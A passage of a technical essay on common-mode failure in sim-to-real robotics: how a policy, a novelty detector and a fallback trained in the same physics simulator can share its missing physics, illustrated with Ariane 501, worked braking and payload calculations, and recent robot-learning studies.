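# Shared simulator errors in a robot's policy, novelty detector and fallback

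## A robot policy, its alarm and its fallback, all from one simulator

A robot policy is a program that turns sensor readings into motor commands many times a second. Today the policy is often a neural network trained by trial and error in a physics simulator, a program that computes how the robot's body, motors and surroundings affect one another. In their survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) credit this method with four-legged robots that cross difficult terrain and racing drones that beat human champions. They also give the usual objection that every simulator is an approximation, so a simulated robot and a real one never behave quite alike.

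Builders therefore often add a novelty detector and a fallback. The detector monitors the robot as it runs and raises an alarm when conditions look unfamiliar or failure looks likely. The fallback, which may be a second controller or a safe stop, then takes over. Together they form a protection channel, which works only if both parts work. But builders often make both parts with the same simulator that trained the policy, so an effect missing from that simulator is missing from the training of all three.

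### How control passes from the policy to the fallback

Control engineers have long used a version of this layout, the Simplex architecture, in which a simple, trusted controller backs up a complex one. Agile But Safe, a 2024 system for four-legged robots, has the same layout with learned parts. *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent case that uses the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints.

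A walking policy drives the robot while a monitor takes in the height and tilt of the torso, its velocities, and the position and speed of every joint. The monitor uses these to compute two numbers. One is a forecast of how well the fallback, a balancing policy, would do if it took over at that instant. The other is an uncertainty score, which is high when the state is unlike the monitor's training data. If either number crosses its threshold, a switch gives control to the balancing policy until the robot stands still.

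The forecast has an exact definition:

V(x) = E[ min g(x_k), for k from 0 to 150 ]

Here x is the present state, and x_k is the state k steps later with the balancing policy in control. Each step lasts 0.02 seconds. The score g is zero or negative when the robot is upright and still. V is the average, over many possible futures, of the lowest score the balancing policy reaches within three seconds, so a low V means the robot can probably recover.

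That average is over simulated futures. Feng and colleagues ran the balancing policy from a narrow set of starting states, recorded how each run went, and fitted the monitor's network to the results. They then trained another policy to push the simulated robot into states where the monitor was still uncertain, and ran the balancing policy again from there. Thirty rounds took about six hours. They didn't place the robot directly in arbitrary poses, which would have been quicker, because small errors in a pose make rigid bodies overlap in the simulator, and the resulting numerical artifacts corrupt the data.

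### Why builders use one simulator for everything

The obvious reason to use a simulator is the cost of damaging real robots. In one test, Feng and colleagues deliberately degraded a walking policy with sensor noise and blackouts. The simulated robot fell in 35 percent of trials without the monitor and in 10.6 percent with it. That comparison alone took hundreds of falls, any of which could break a real humanoid. Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues (2026), in *Failing Gracefully*, describe the scarcity of real failure data as a major bottleneck for household robots. They therefore simulate stuck joints, drifting sensors and weak grips in MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator.

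The other reason is that a detector has to separate one particular policy's normal behaviour from trouble, and a gait that is normal for one policy may be a stumble for another. In *RAPT*, Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2026) collected normal behaviour by running finished policies for walking, dancing and throwing in Isaac Lab, a simulator from Nvidia. They trained a network on the sensor traces, and readings that the network rates as very improbable set off an alarm. The robot may then stop, fall in a controlled way or make a recovery movement. The monitor of Feng and colleagues also depends on a particular controller, in their case the fallback, because V forecasts the success of one balancing policy and would be wrong for another. Either way, the builder needs many runs of one specific controller, and the simulator that already contains the robot and the controller can supply them within hours.

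Fallbacks are built in a similar way. In *Recova* (2026), a system for robot arms, the task policy and the recovery policy (a learned fallback) both start from one simulated twin of the workstation. Real runs then improve both, because the twin cannot capture every way things go wrong at the real workstation. Munn and colleagues can also use real data, setting the alarm thresholds either from simulated runs or from a few minutes of verified normal running on the real robot.

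*Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025) presents a system with separate components for the task, anomaly detection and recovery, so the same protection can serve many types of policy. But separate modules can still rest on the same assumptions about friction, motors and contact.

### Domain randomization, and what lies outside it

Builders know that their simulators are wrong in detail, and their usual answer is domain randomization. Let θ stand for the simulator's adjustable parameters, such as friction or payload. The simulator computes the next state from the present state s and the action a:

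s′ = f(s, a; θ)

Domain randomization draws a new θ from a chosen range at the start of each training episode instead of fixing θ at a best guess. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) describes the result as a family of simulators. A policy that works across the whole family has a fair chance of working on a real robot whose exact θ is unknown.

Qian, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot*, varied ground friction between 0.2 and 1.25 and motor strength between 0.8 and 1.2 times its normal value. According to the textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), such ranges help when the real robot falls within or near them, but offer no guarantee under arbitrary conditions. Builders can't simply make the ranges enormous, because a policy trained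 across very different conditions may become overcautious even on an ordinary robot.

Suppose a robot trained on those ranges steps onto ice with a friction coefficient of 0.1. This is an out-of-range parameter, meaning that the function f still describes the situation but θ lies outside the range covered in training. Anyone who thinks of ice can set friction to 0.1 in the same simulator and test, before the robot leaves the laboratory, whether the policy keeps the robot walking, whether the detector raises an alarm and whether the fallback keeps it upright.

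Suppose instead that the simulator is missing some physics. The motors weaken as they heat up, but the simulator doesn't model heat. Then no value of θ makes f right, because the next state depends on temperature, which s does not include. The survey by Aljalbout and colleagues separates wrong parameter values from unmodeled effects such as wear and heat. Domain randomization handles wrong parameter values much better than unmodeled effects because, as *World Models* (2026) points out, it varies parameters inside a fixed physics engine whose structure may itself be wrong. *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (2026) calls structural mismatch, which includes play in the gears, delays and contact effects, the dominant error in real transfers.

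Heat is a good example because it is simple physics that locomotion simulators commonly omit. In the single-motor model that Qian and colleagues use, the temperature T follows

C · dT/dt = I²R − (T − T_env)/R_th

where C is the motor's heat capacity, I the current, R the electrical resistance of the windings, T_env the temperature of the surroundings and R_th the thermal resistance between motor and surroundings. Heat enters with the square of the current, so roughly with the square of the torque, and leaks away slowly.

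*From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion* (Ségas, Opra and colleagues, 2026) tested a policy trained without regard to motor temperature. A four-legged Unitree Go2, walking at 1 metre per second with 5 kg on its back, overheated and shut down after 19 minutes. The load was within the 0 to 5 kg range used in training, but training episodes last seconds and motors take tens of minutes to heat up. An extra 10 watts of heating raises a motor's temperature by only about half a degree in 20 seconds, but by roughly twenty degrees in the long run.

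This case ended in an automatic shutdown at about 86 °C, so it is weak evidence about motors that lose strength gradually. A battery with sagging voltage is a closer example. Aljalbout and colleagues note that available motor torque scales with battery voltage, which drops under load and with age, and that simulators rarely model any of this.

The two problems overlap somewhat. A motor strength of 0.8 can briefly approximate a hot motor, and a policy trained with weak motors may cope with one. But that value is drawn at the start of an episode and stays fixed however hard the robot works, so the simulator still omits the link between the robot's effort and its later weakness. Missing physics can also be added once someone has identified it. Qian and colleagues added a thermal model of the whole robot to their simulator, Isaac Gym, and then randomized the surrounding temperature between 0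 and 35 °C.

### Common-mode failure and Ariane 5 flight 501

When several components fail together for the same reason, reliability engineers call it a common-mode or common-cause failure. A standard example is the first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5 on 4 June 1996.

The rocket carried two inertial reference systems, which measure attitude and motion. One was active, and the other ran alongside it as a backup that the main computer would switch to if the active unit failed. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the two had identical hardware and software. About 37 seconds into the flight sequence, the backup's software tried to convert a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit signed integer, which can't hold a value above 32,767. The number was too large and the code had no protection against this, so the unit's processor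 shut down, as the specification required after any such error. The active unit failed the same way about 0.05 seconds later.

The main computer now had no working backup to switch to. It treated the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the nozzles to their extreme position, and the rocket broke up. The European Space Agency's public summary, *Ariane 501* (1996), describes the two failures as simultaneous, but according to the board's timing, the backup failed first.

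The software came from Ariane 4, on which the number could not grow that large, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster. The routine that failed served no purpose after lift-off. The board traced the shutdown rule to the Ariane programme's habit of planning only for random hardware failures. An identical backup protects against those failures but not against a design error that both units contain. Testing missed the error partly because engineers replaced both units in the full-system simulations with software that imitated their output. The board concluded that tests with the real units could have exposed the fault.

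Ariane is only a partial comparison for robots, because its two units ran the same code on the same flight and were almost certain to fail together once the number grew too large. A robot's policy, detector and fallback are different programs with different jobs, though their training data comes from the same source. A detector with no model of heat might still raise an alarm when the motors get hot, because the joints begin to lag behind their commands. A shared simulator makes it possible for the three to fail together, but we would need evidence to know how likely that is.

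### A question that ADAM DMS left open

Robertson and Manghwani (2022) raise this worry about their own work in *Assured Autonomy Using Dynamic Monitors and Simulation (ADAM DMS)*, a final report to the US Air Force Research Laboratory. They describe a protection channel for a quadcopter that they learned from simulation. They used a simulator for the usual reason, that crashing thousands of jet fighters to gather data would be too expensive. The normal controller was ArduPilot, a conventional autopilot, so only the monitor and the recovery controller were learned.

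To build the monitor, they knocked the simulated quadcopter to various roll and pitch angles, in winds of up to 4 metres per second, and recorded whether ArduPilot saved it or it crashed. A small neural network then learned to predict a crash from six motion-sensor readings. The recovery controller learned by trial and error from states just beyond those ArduPilot could handle. After weeks of training, it could rescue the craft even from upside down, given enough height. A component called the "big switch" passed control between ArduPilot and the recovery controller.

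The monitor was right in 91 to 93 percent of cases, but those cases came from the same simulated flights as its training data, so the figure measures agreement with the simulator. Robertson and Manghwani recognized this problem and asked "how will we know?" if the weaknesses of the physical craft were completely different from the simulated ones. They suggested letting the recovery controller observe normal flight and correct itself, for instance if hovering took slightly more thrust than in simulation. They said this suits differences that are largely parametric. A level hover would not reveal an effect that appears only when the craft is tumbling.

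They planned to start by moving a policy from a crude, fast simulator to a more detailed one, but the project ended before they could make this work. Even a successful experiment would not have tested the physical quadcopter. Their question remains open, and it is harder when the normal controller also comes from the simulator. When a robot meets physics that its simulator leaves out, do the policy, the novelty detector and the fallback fail together? How far can a second simulator, hardware data or a simpler fallback prevent this?

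## How a novelty detector takes over the simulator's gaps

Building a novelty detector requires collecting examples of normal operation, choosing which signals to watch and setting the alarm threshold. Some detectors also learn from failures, which requires defining what counts as a failure. A simulator can influence all of these choices.

### Where the simulator enters

The simulator's gaps most obviously enter the detector through its examples of normal operation. In RAPT, the humanoid monitor that Munn and colleagues trained in Isaac Lab, a network learns to reconstruct the robot's sensor readings from their recent history. For each reading, it outputs an expected value and a spread, and a reading far outside that spread gets a high score. A different version, which worked better for walking, predicts the next readings from the previous ones and the last motor command. That version learns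 how a simulated robot responds to a command, including any errors in the simulated response.

The simulator also limits which signals the detector can use, because it can supply only the quantities it computes. Many real robots report the temperature of each motor. *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an outdoor test in which the hip motors reached their overheating threshold of 85 °C under the manufacturer's controller, and the temperature log shows the rise. But a simulator that doesn't model heat can't provide temperatures for the training data, so a detector trained on that data will normally leave that sensor out. The torque readings may not help either, since on this robot the motor controller estimates torque instead of measuring it directly.

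Some detectors take their signals from the policy itself. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) reuses the policy's encoder, the part of the network that condenses camera images into a short list of numbers. This lets the detector learn from few runs and respond to changes that matter to the policy. But if the encoder discards a detail, the detector can't recover it. The paper's policies learned from demonstrations, but an encoder that learned in a simulator would also pass its omissions on to the detector.

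Failure labels often come from automatic rules. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) used a simulator to label a robot arm's failed attempts. For example, an object counts as dropped if it falls by more than 0.06 simulator units and ends up more than 0.12 units from the gripper. They had not checked these labels by hand. Even perfect rules can only label failures that the simulator produces. If simulated motors never overheat, the detector gets no examples of the minutes before a motor overheats.

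Builders usually set the alarm threshold from normal runs alone. Römer and colleagues use conformal prediction, a statistical method that picks a threshold from a sample of successful runs to keep the false alarm rate on similar new runs below a chosen level. The method gives no guarantee about missed failures because it uses no failed runs. If the sample comes from a simulator, the guarantee about false alarms holds only for simulated runs.

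### Why missing physics can still raise the alarm

A detector may still notice an effect that its simulator lacks. It may notice a hot robot's lagging joints, for example, because that requires only a good model of normal joints. On this view, missing physics is close to an ideal target, because the simulator never produces the effect, which therefore looks improbable as soon as it reaches the sensors. Harirchi and Ozay (2016) argue more generally, in *Guaranteed Model-Based Fault Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems*, that because a machine can fail in infinitely many ways, recognising abnormal behaviour without modelling each kind of failure is an advantage.

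Hardware results support this argument. Munn and colleagues ran RAPT on a physical Unitree G1 in 15 normal runs and 63 runs with a disturbance, such as a push, a collision, an added load, a delay or a motor failure. Together with a simple check for readings outside their usual range, RAPT caught 56 of the 63 and raised one false alarm. Three standard detectors trained on the same simulated data each caught only 16 to 18, so the detector's design matters a great deal, as well as the source of its data. RAPT also revealed an unplanned mistake in the control settings of the wrist motors. However, a simulator can represent most of the planned disturbances, so the 56 catches are only indirect evidence about missing physics.

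Yu and Liu (2026) report an even better figure in *Neural Fidelity Calibration for Informative Sim-to-Real Adaptation*. Their detector flagged all 2,160 anomalous trajectories when a real four-wheeled Jackal robot with a broken front axle drove over laboratory floors, snow, mud and wet grass. The detector compares a reference stretch of driving with a recent two-second stretch. It learned only from simulated pairs, some with the same physical parameters in both stretches and some with new parameters in the second.

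This result is weaker evidence because the simulated training data allowed for broken wheels, so the fault was not missing physics. The axle was also broken in every real scenario, so the test can't measure how often the detector would flag a healthy robot. Yu and Liu's test between two simulators gives some idea of the false alarm rate. They trained detectors in Genesis and ran them in MuJoCo on several kinds of robot. The detectors caught 97 percent of anomalies on flat ground with 1 percent false alarms, and 80 percent on rough ground with 7 percent false alarms.

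Physics missing from the simulator can trigger the novelty detector if it changes a monitored signal, the change exceeds the threshold, and no permitted condition would look the same, but any of these requirements can fail.

### Effects that the watched signals do not show

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, studied a robot arm that held a pan of wax on a hotplate. A safety filter, which combines a detector and a fallback, had to lift the pan before the wax exceeded 72 °C. The filter relied on a world model, a network that learns from recorded runs to predict how a scene will change after each action. One version used only a colour camera, and the other also had an infrared camera. In 20 trials, the filter with infrared always lifted the pan in time, while the colour-only filter failed 85 percent of the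 time.

Kim and colleagues also measured how much an image reduced uncertainty about whether the wax was too hot. A colour image removed about 22 percent of the uncertainty, and an infrared image about 80 percent. Yet a simple classifier that used only colour images was right 87 percent of the time, mainly because most of the images showed safe wax. Its accuracy fell to 63 percent when safe and unsafe images counted equally. A builder who saw only the 87 percent figure could easily conclude that the colour camera was good enough.

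In a second task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. A colour camera can show a spill once it happens, but not whether the bottle is full beforehand. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the colour-only model predicted less than a 20 percent chance of a spill for more than half of the movements that caused one. With a touch sensor on the gripper, the model made this mistake only once.

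These world models learned from real robot data, so no physics simulator caused the problem. The experiments show how much harm a missing signal can do. A simulator can cause the same problem when it leaves out a signal, such as motor temperature.

### Thresholds loosened on hardware

A healthy real robot also differs from its simulator, so a detector whose thresholds were set in simulation may raise alarms when nothing is wrong. Munn and colleagues consider these alarms useful for debugging because they show where the simulator and robot differ. For operation, they calibrate the thresholds on the real robot, and in their hardware test they used three normal runs of one minute each. RAPT's threshold for each reading is the highest score in those runs plus five standard deviations.

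This can hide later faults. Suppose the score for a knee reading never exceeds 2 in simulation, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The threshold is 2 + 5 × 0.2 = 3. The real knee has a kind of friction that the simulator lacks, so its score reaches 6 in the hardware runs, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The new threshold is 6 + 5 × 0.5 = 8.5. A later fault that scores 7 would exceed the old threshold but not the new one. Munn and colleagues acknowledge that looser thresholds give fewer false alarms but later or missed detections.

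This mostly affects differences that are already present during calibration, such as constant friction. One-minute calibration runs end long before the motors get hot, so a hot motor could still look unusual afterwards. But hot motors could come to count as normal if long runs are later added to the calibration data. That would be a natural response to a false alarm like RAPT's only one, which came in a deliberately difficult ten-minute run.

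Calibration on hardware is still usually better than the alternative. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) studied failure detectors for robot arms that follow written instructions. The researchers warn that thresholds set in familiar conditions become unreliable when the scene or the wording changes, so they added runs with clutter, new objects and reworded instructions. A detector trained in simulation and calibrated on real runs of this kind did better than one trained and calibrated on the smaller set of real runs alone. They caution that performance may still drop in conditions the added runs don't cover.

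Römer and colleagues reduce false alarms by sounding the alarm only when the camera images are unfamiliar and the policy's proposed actions are also widely scattered. This makes sense for a policy that copes with many new situations. It is riskier for a policy that is confidently wrong, because its actions may not scatter enough to trigger the alarm. Munn and colleagues warn that policies that look robust in simulation can be confidently wrong on real robots.

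### A hot motor that looks like a payload

An effect can also change the watched signals a lot and still raise no alarm, because it looks like something the detector has learned to accept. Many detectors compare the motion that a model predicts with the motion that the sensors measure. With f and θ as in the earlier description of domain randomization, and s_k and a_k for the robot's state and action at step k, the prediction error is

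e_k(θ) = | s_(k+1) − f(s_k, a_k; θ) |

Let Θ be the range of parameters used in training and ε the alarm threshold. If the detector accepts any parameters in Θ, an effect is invisible to it over a stretch of time when

some θ in Θ gives e_k(θ) ≤ ε at every step k.

Harirchi and Ozay define abnormal behaviour similarly for systems that switch between sets of linear equations. They count a record of inputs and outputs as abnormal only if no permitted combination of states, noise and parameters could have produced it. A fault whose records all match those of a healthy system is therefore undetectable.

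Suppose a 15 kg robot moves in a straight line. It commands a force of 60 N, and its model predicts an acceleration of 60/15 = 4 m/s². But the motors are hot and deliver only 45 N, so the sensors measure 45/15 = 3 m/s². The model accounts for payload but not heat, and a total mass of 60/3 = 20 kg fits the measurement exactly, so the robot appears to carry 5 kg. With that payload, the prediction error is zero. If training covered payloads from 0 to 5 kg, the estimate is also within range, so the novelty detector raises no alarm.

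The motors in this example run at 45/60 = 0.75 of their normal strength, which is outside the range of 0.8 to 1.2 that Qian and colleagues used in training. But even if the builder's range excludes motors this weak, the detector still accepts them because of the payload range. Combining permitted values lowers the predicted acceleration further. With a 5 kg payload and a motor strength of 0.8, the model predicts 0.8 × 60/20 = 2.4 m/s². A robot with no payload would have to lose 40 percent of its force before its acceleration fell below that.

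A detector that assumed a mass of exactly 15 kg would find an error of 1 m/s² and might well raise the alarm, but it might also raise it whenever someone loaded the robot. The problem can also arise with a detector that doesn't estimate the mass. If its training runs include loaded robots, an acceleration of 3 m/s² after a 60 N command is one of the normal cases.

Harirchi and Ozay suggest that a fault which causes no abnormal behaviour may not matter much in operation, but this one could. A controller that treats the robot as 20 kg and wants 4 m/s² will command 80 N. The hot motors deliver only three quarters of that, 60 N, which accelerates the real 15 kg robot at exactly 4 m/s². The prediction is right again, but if the motor current follows the command, heating rises by a factor of (80/60)², or about 1.8. The error may also show when the robot is pushed. A sideways shove of 30 N would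 accelerate a 20 kg robot by 1.5 m/s² but accelerates the real one by 2 m/s², so the robot has less margin against a fall than its model predicts.

A detector on a real robot has more information than in this one-dimensional example. Ségas and colleagues found that walking heats mainly a few joint motors, and a payload on the back would not usually produce the same uneven pattern. Tracking changes over time also helps, since a payload doesn't normally grow while the robot walks. Harirchi and Ozay call a fault T-detectable if no record of T steps could come from both the healthy and the faulty system, so a fault that is invisible over a short stretch may become detectable over a longer one. But the detector has to compare stretches that are far enough apart. Yu and Liu acknowledge that slow changes produce little signal in their detector.

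Builders already face this ambiguity when they tune simulators. *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning* (2025) fits a robot's mass, centre of mass, inertia and motor characteristics together from recorded motion. If the motion doesn't separate the effects of mass and motor strength, an error in one can offset an error in the other. Yu and Liu likewise note that a short record may not determine the parameters uniquely. In their Jackal tests, the calibration software represented the broken axle as a front-left wheel with almost no damping, which accurately described a wheel spinning freely. The alarm still worked because their detector detects changes in the parameters, even when the new values are within range.

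### A learned world model as the simulator

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) addresses the case where one model trains both the detector and the fallback. The simulator is a learned world model, used to train the fallback and a value function that predicts whether the fallback can still prevent a failure.

The first experiment shows why this is dangerous, using a simulated car that has to avoid a forbidden region. The world model's training data contained no examples of entering the region. When the model predicted a drive into it, the imagined car jumped to a safe place instead. A detector that checks only whether the predicted state looks familiar will accept this prediction, because the strange part is the jump and not the state.

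Seo and colleagues therefore check the step from one state to the next. They train several small networks, five in the robot-arm experiments, to predict the world model's next state. The networks learn from the same recorded runs but start from different random settings, and their predictions tend to differ more where the data is sparse. The measure of disagreement removes the randomness that each network already predicts, so a familiar event doesn't count as unfamiliar just because its outcome is unpredictable. They set the threshold using conformal prediction on separate normal runs, and train the fallback to treat any step above it as a failure.

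The policy keeps control as long as its proposed action leads to a state with a good forecast and the networks' predictions for that step agree. Otherwise the fallback takes over. If the predictions for the fallback's action also disagree, the robot halts and a person has to step in. In a test with the block-stacking game Jenga, the system carried on after a block changed colour but halted when the camera image changed drastically.

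The main numbers come from a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. Seo and colleagues ran each system from 1,000 random starting positions:

| System | Failed | Succeeded safely | Ran out of time | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 41% | 58% | 1% | 0% |
| Filter without the disagreement check | 30% | 68% | 1% | 7% |
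| Filter with the disagreement check | 20% | 72% | 8% | 38% |

The disagreement check cut failures by a third compared with the plain filter, but it overrode the policy about five times as often. On a real arm, the researchers replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled a Jenga tower, and the tower fell less often with the check than without it.

The car experiments also provide a rare measurement of how much a looser threshold weakens detection. The system recognised 95 percent of unsafe states with the calibrated threshold, but only 43 percent when Seo and colleagues raised the threshold by 0.3.

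Disagreement among the networks is a good sign that data is sparse, but their agreement is weaker evidence that a prediction is right, because networks that learn from the same runs can all make the same mistake. Seo and colleagues warn that predictions can be wrong even in familiar conditions. If all five networks had learned from robots with cool motors, they might agree on the wrong motion for a robot with a hot motor, because the inputs look ordinary without a temperature signal. The Jenga model learned from 720 runs on the real arm, so its gaps come from what those runs missed, not from a physics engine. The system also assumes that no unknown disturbance occurs during operation, which rules out much of what a missing-physics test would have to examine.

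### A failure detector trained on one kind of trouble

Mahato and Ren tested how well a detector carries over from one disturbance to another. The policy was OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter network that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. They ran it on five simulated tasks, with 100 attempts per condition. Covering part of the image with a black rectangle cut the policy's success rate from 57 to 17 percent. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the network's internal activity to recognise the last steps before a failure.

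They report the result as an AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the detector gives a higher score to a random step from shortly before a failure than to a random step from an ordinary stretch. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.972 on attempts with the black rectangle, so it ranked about 3 pairs in 100 wrongly. Mahato and Ren then shifted the camera image instead, without retraining the probe, and the AUROC fell to 0.689, or about 31 wrong pairs in 100. The probe lost most of its advantage over guessing but still did better than chance, so it had learned something beyond the black rectangle.

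The first figure is probably too high, because the training and test attempts used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed. The shifted-camera test shared them too, so even its weaker result may overstate performance in new situations. The drop shows that experience with one disturbance may transfer poorly to another. Both disturbances changed only the image, not the simulated physics, so the results don't show how the probe would respond to hot motors or worn gears.

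A good AUROC also doesn't guarantee a usable alarm, because ordinary steps far outnumber the steps before a failure. With the threshold set so that 5 percent of steps in undisturbed attempts exceeded it, the best probe gave an average of 3.32 separate warnings per undisturbed attempt. Some of these may have been justified, since the policy failed 43 of its 100 undisturbed attempts. But a robot that switched to its fallback at every warning would rarely finish a task without interruption, and its operators would have a strong reason to raise the threshold.

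## How a fallback controller takes over the same gaps

A correct alarm helps only if the fallback can still save the robot when it takes over. A learned fallback gets both its actions and its safe set from its simulator. The actions include how hard to brake or which way to swerve. The safe set is the set of states from which the fallback can still avoid failure, and the builder uses it to decide how long the switch can wait. If the simulator leaves out some physics, both can be wrong. The alarm may then come too late for the real robot, or trigger a manoeuvre that works only in simulation.

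### Learning the actions and the safe set together

Builders often learn both in one training run. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) describes a simulated car whose fallback and safe set both come from trial and error in one simulator. Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, did something similar for a full-size car that has to stay on a track. They define the safe set through a number V:

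V(x) = max over controls [ min over disturbances [ smallest ℓ(x_k) ] ]

Here x is the car's present state, x_k is its state k steps later, and ℓ is the distance from the car's centre to the nearest edge of the track. V is positive if the car can stay on the track for the next 12 seconds despite the worst disturbance the model allows. A network learns to approximate V, and a recovery policy learns alongside it. On the road, a filter tests 129 possible commands and applies the acceptable one closest to the driver's command. If none is acceptable, the recovery policy takes over. Agile But Safe likewise uses a reach-avoid value, a learned number that predicts whether the policy will reach its goal without a collision, to determine when its robot's fallback starts.

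V and the recovery policy depend on the same tyre equations. If those equations overstate the grip in a hard turn, V is too high in fast corners and the recovery policy relies on turns that need more grip than the tyres have.

Physics missing from a simulator can make learned actions fail on a real robot. *PGDG* (2026) describes a two-armed robot that learned to handle a cardboard box in a simulator that treats the box as rigid. In 40 real trials of each task, the main failure was unexpected slipping. The researchers attribute this mostly to friction and contact, because real cardboard compresses and its edges round off, which lowers the grip and changes the direction of the contact forces. Policies that had learned recovery behaviour in this simulator still beat a simpler alternative on all four real tasks, so the missing physics weakened the recoveries but did not make them useless.

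### A switch point that comes too late

Suppose a robot moves at speed v towards an obstacle, and its fallback is to brake. Friction can slow it by at most μg, where μ is the friction coefficient and g is 9.81 m/s², so the stopping distance is

d = v²/(2μg)

At 3 m/s, the robot stops in 1.15 m if μ is 0.4, but needs 4.59 m if μ is 0.1. If a builder trains at 0.4 and sets the switch point 1.15 m from the obstacle, the robot starts braking about 3.4 m too late on the slippery floor and hits the obstacle at 2.6 m/s. The novelty detector may have recognised the slippery floor, but braking can't prevent the collision if the alarm comes less than 4.59 m from the obstacle.

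The fallback can also choose the wrong manoeuvre. Suppose the robot could avoid the obstacle by moving 0.3 m sideways. If it uses all its grip to swerve, this takes √(2 × 0.3/(μg)) seconds, during which it travels 1.17 m forward at μ = 0.4 and 2.35 m at μ = 0.1. Braking needs slightly less room than swerving at μ = 0.4, so a fallback trained at that value may learn to brake, even though swerving needs only about half as much room as braking at μ = 0.1. If the alarm comes 3 m before the obstacle at the lower friction, the robot could still swerve, but a fallback that has learned to brake will hit the obstacle.

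In simulation, Sahin and colleagues found a violation rate of 40 to 43 percent when the filter's friction coefficient was wrong by 0.20, and about 90 percent when it was wrong by 0.30. A filter set for too much grip also intervened less often, so a builder who counted interventions might think the car was driving more safely. The method worked well with suitable settings, and the real car stayed within its lateral limits in every hardware session, even close to the limit of its tyres' grip.

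A safety margin protects against a limited amount of simulator error. *ConDR* (2026) tested this in a simulated chase, where a filter had to keep a vehicle from being caught by a pursuer. It trained filters with margins of 0, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10, then made the pursuer faster and the evader slower than the filter's model allowed. Each filter's collision rate held steady until the speed error roughly equalled the margin, then rose. A margin of 0.05 therefore covered an error of about 5 percent in each speed. Larger margins also made the learned safe set less accurate. To choose a margin, a builder has to know roughly how wrong the simulator is, which is hard to estimate for an effect nobody has noticed.

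### Friction that changes with speed

In the braking example, friction is an out-of-range parameter, so a wider training range can cover it. A film of water is harder to represent. Water needs time to escape from under a wheel, so grip falls as speed rises. Suppose the friction coefficient is

μ(v) = 0.4 − 0.1v

with v in metres per second, so that it is 0.4 near standstill and 0.1 at 3 m/s. The robot regains grip as it slows, and its stopping distance is

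d = ∫ u/(μ(u)g) du, for u from 0 to v

This gives 0.39 m from 1.5 m/s and 2.59 m from 3 m/s, so doubling the speed makes the distance 6.7 times as long. With a constant μ, d is proportional to v², so doubling the speed would make it exactly 4 times as long. No constant μ can match both stops, however wide the training range is.

This matters for a robot that estimates its grip as it moves. From a stop at 1.5 m/s on the wet floor, the robot estimates μ at about 0.30, well within a range of 0.1 to 0.4. With that value, it should stop from 3 m/s in 1.55 m. It actually needs 2.59 m, so it brakes about a metre too late.

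A fallback that always plans for μ = 0.1 would stop in time, because friction on the film never falls below that at these speeds. But it would start braking 4.59 m before every obstacle, even on a dry floor. Sahin and colleagues avoid this constant caution by giving the filter a friction value for the present conditions. Their model holds that value fixed throughout each forecast, which poorly describes a car slowing down on a wet road.

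### Why training favours the simulator's mistakes

Training compares many behaviours and keeps the ones that score best in simulation. Some score well because they are good, and others because the simulator is wrong in their favour. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call the resulting overestimate the simulation optimization bias. For a policy trained on n simulators with randomly drawn parameters, they define it as

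b = E[ max over π of Ĵ_n(π) ] − max over π of J(π)

Here π is a policy, Ĵ_n(π) is its average score on the n simulators, and J(π) is its average over the whole range of parameters. The first term is the score the best policy appears to achieve, averaged over many random draws of n simulators. The second is the best score any policy can achieve over the whole range. Muratore and colleagues show that b is never negative, building on a general optimization result published by Hobbs and Hepenstal in 1989.

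Suppose two policies both have a true score of 10, but simulator errors randomly add 1 to or subtract 1 from each score. The higher of the two simulated scores is 11 in three cases out of four and 9 in the fourth, so it averages 10.5. The errors average zero for each policy, but picking the policy with the higher score makes the estimate 0.5 too high on average.

Muratore and colleagues also studied the problem on two real machines, a plate that balances a ball and a cart that balances a pole. Policies trained in a single best-guess simulator solved both tasks in simulation, but failed in all but two trials on the real plate and in every trial on the real cart. Policies trained with domain randomization mostly worked. All the policies had more trouble with the cart, which the researchers attributed to effects missing from the simulator, such as wear on a plastic gear.

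The proof concerns luck in drawing the parameters and doesn't directly cover missing physics. The method for estimating the bias also assumes that the real machine lies within the randomized range. Drawing more simulators reduces the effect of luck, but not an error that all the simulators share. Missing physics can also make a simulator too pessimistic, for example by leaving out some of a rubber foot's grip. But training selects whatever behaviour scores best, so it tends to favour behaviour whose score the missing physics would have lowered.

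A robotic fish gives a recent example. Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues (2026), in *All You Need Is Low Fidelity*, trained its swimming policy in MuJoCo, with a fluid model that has no wake. In this model, thrust depends on the square of the tail's speed:

thrust ∝ (A · 2πf)²

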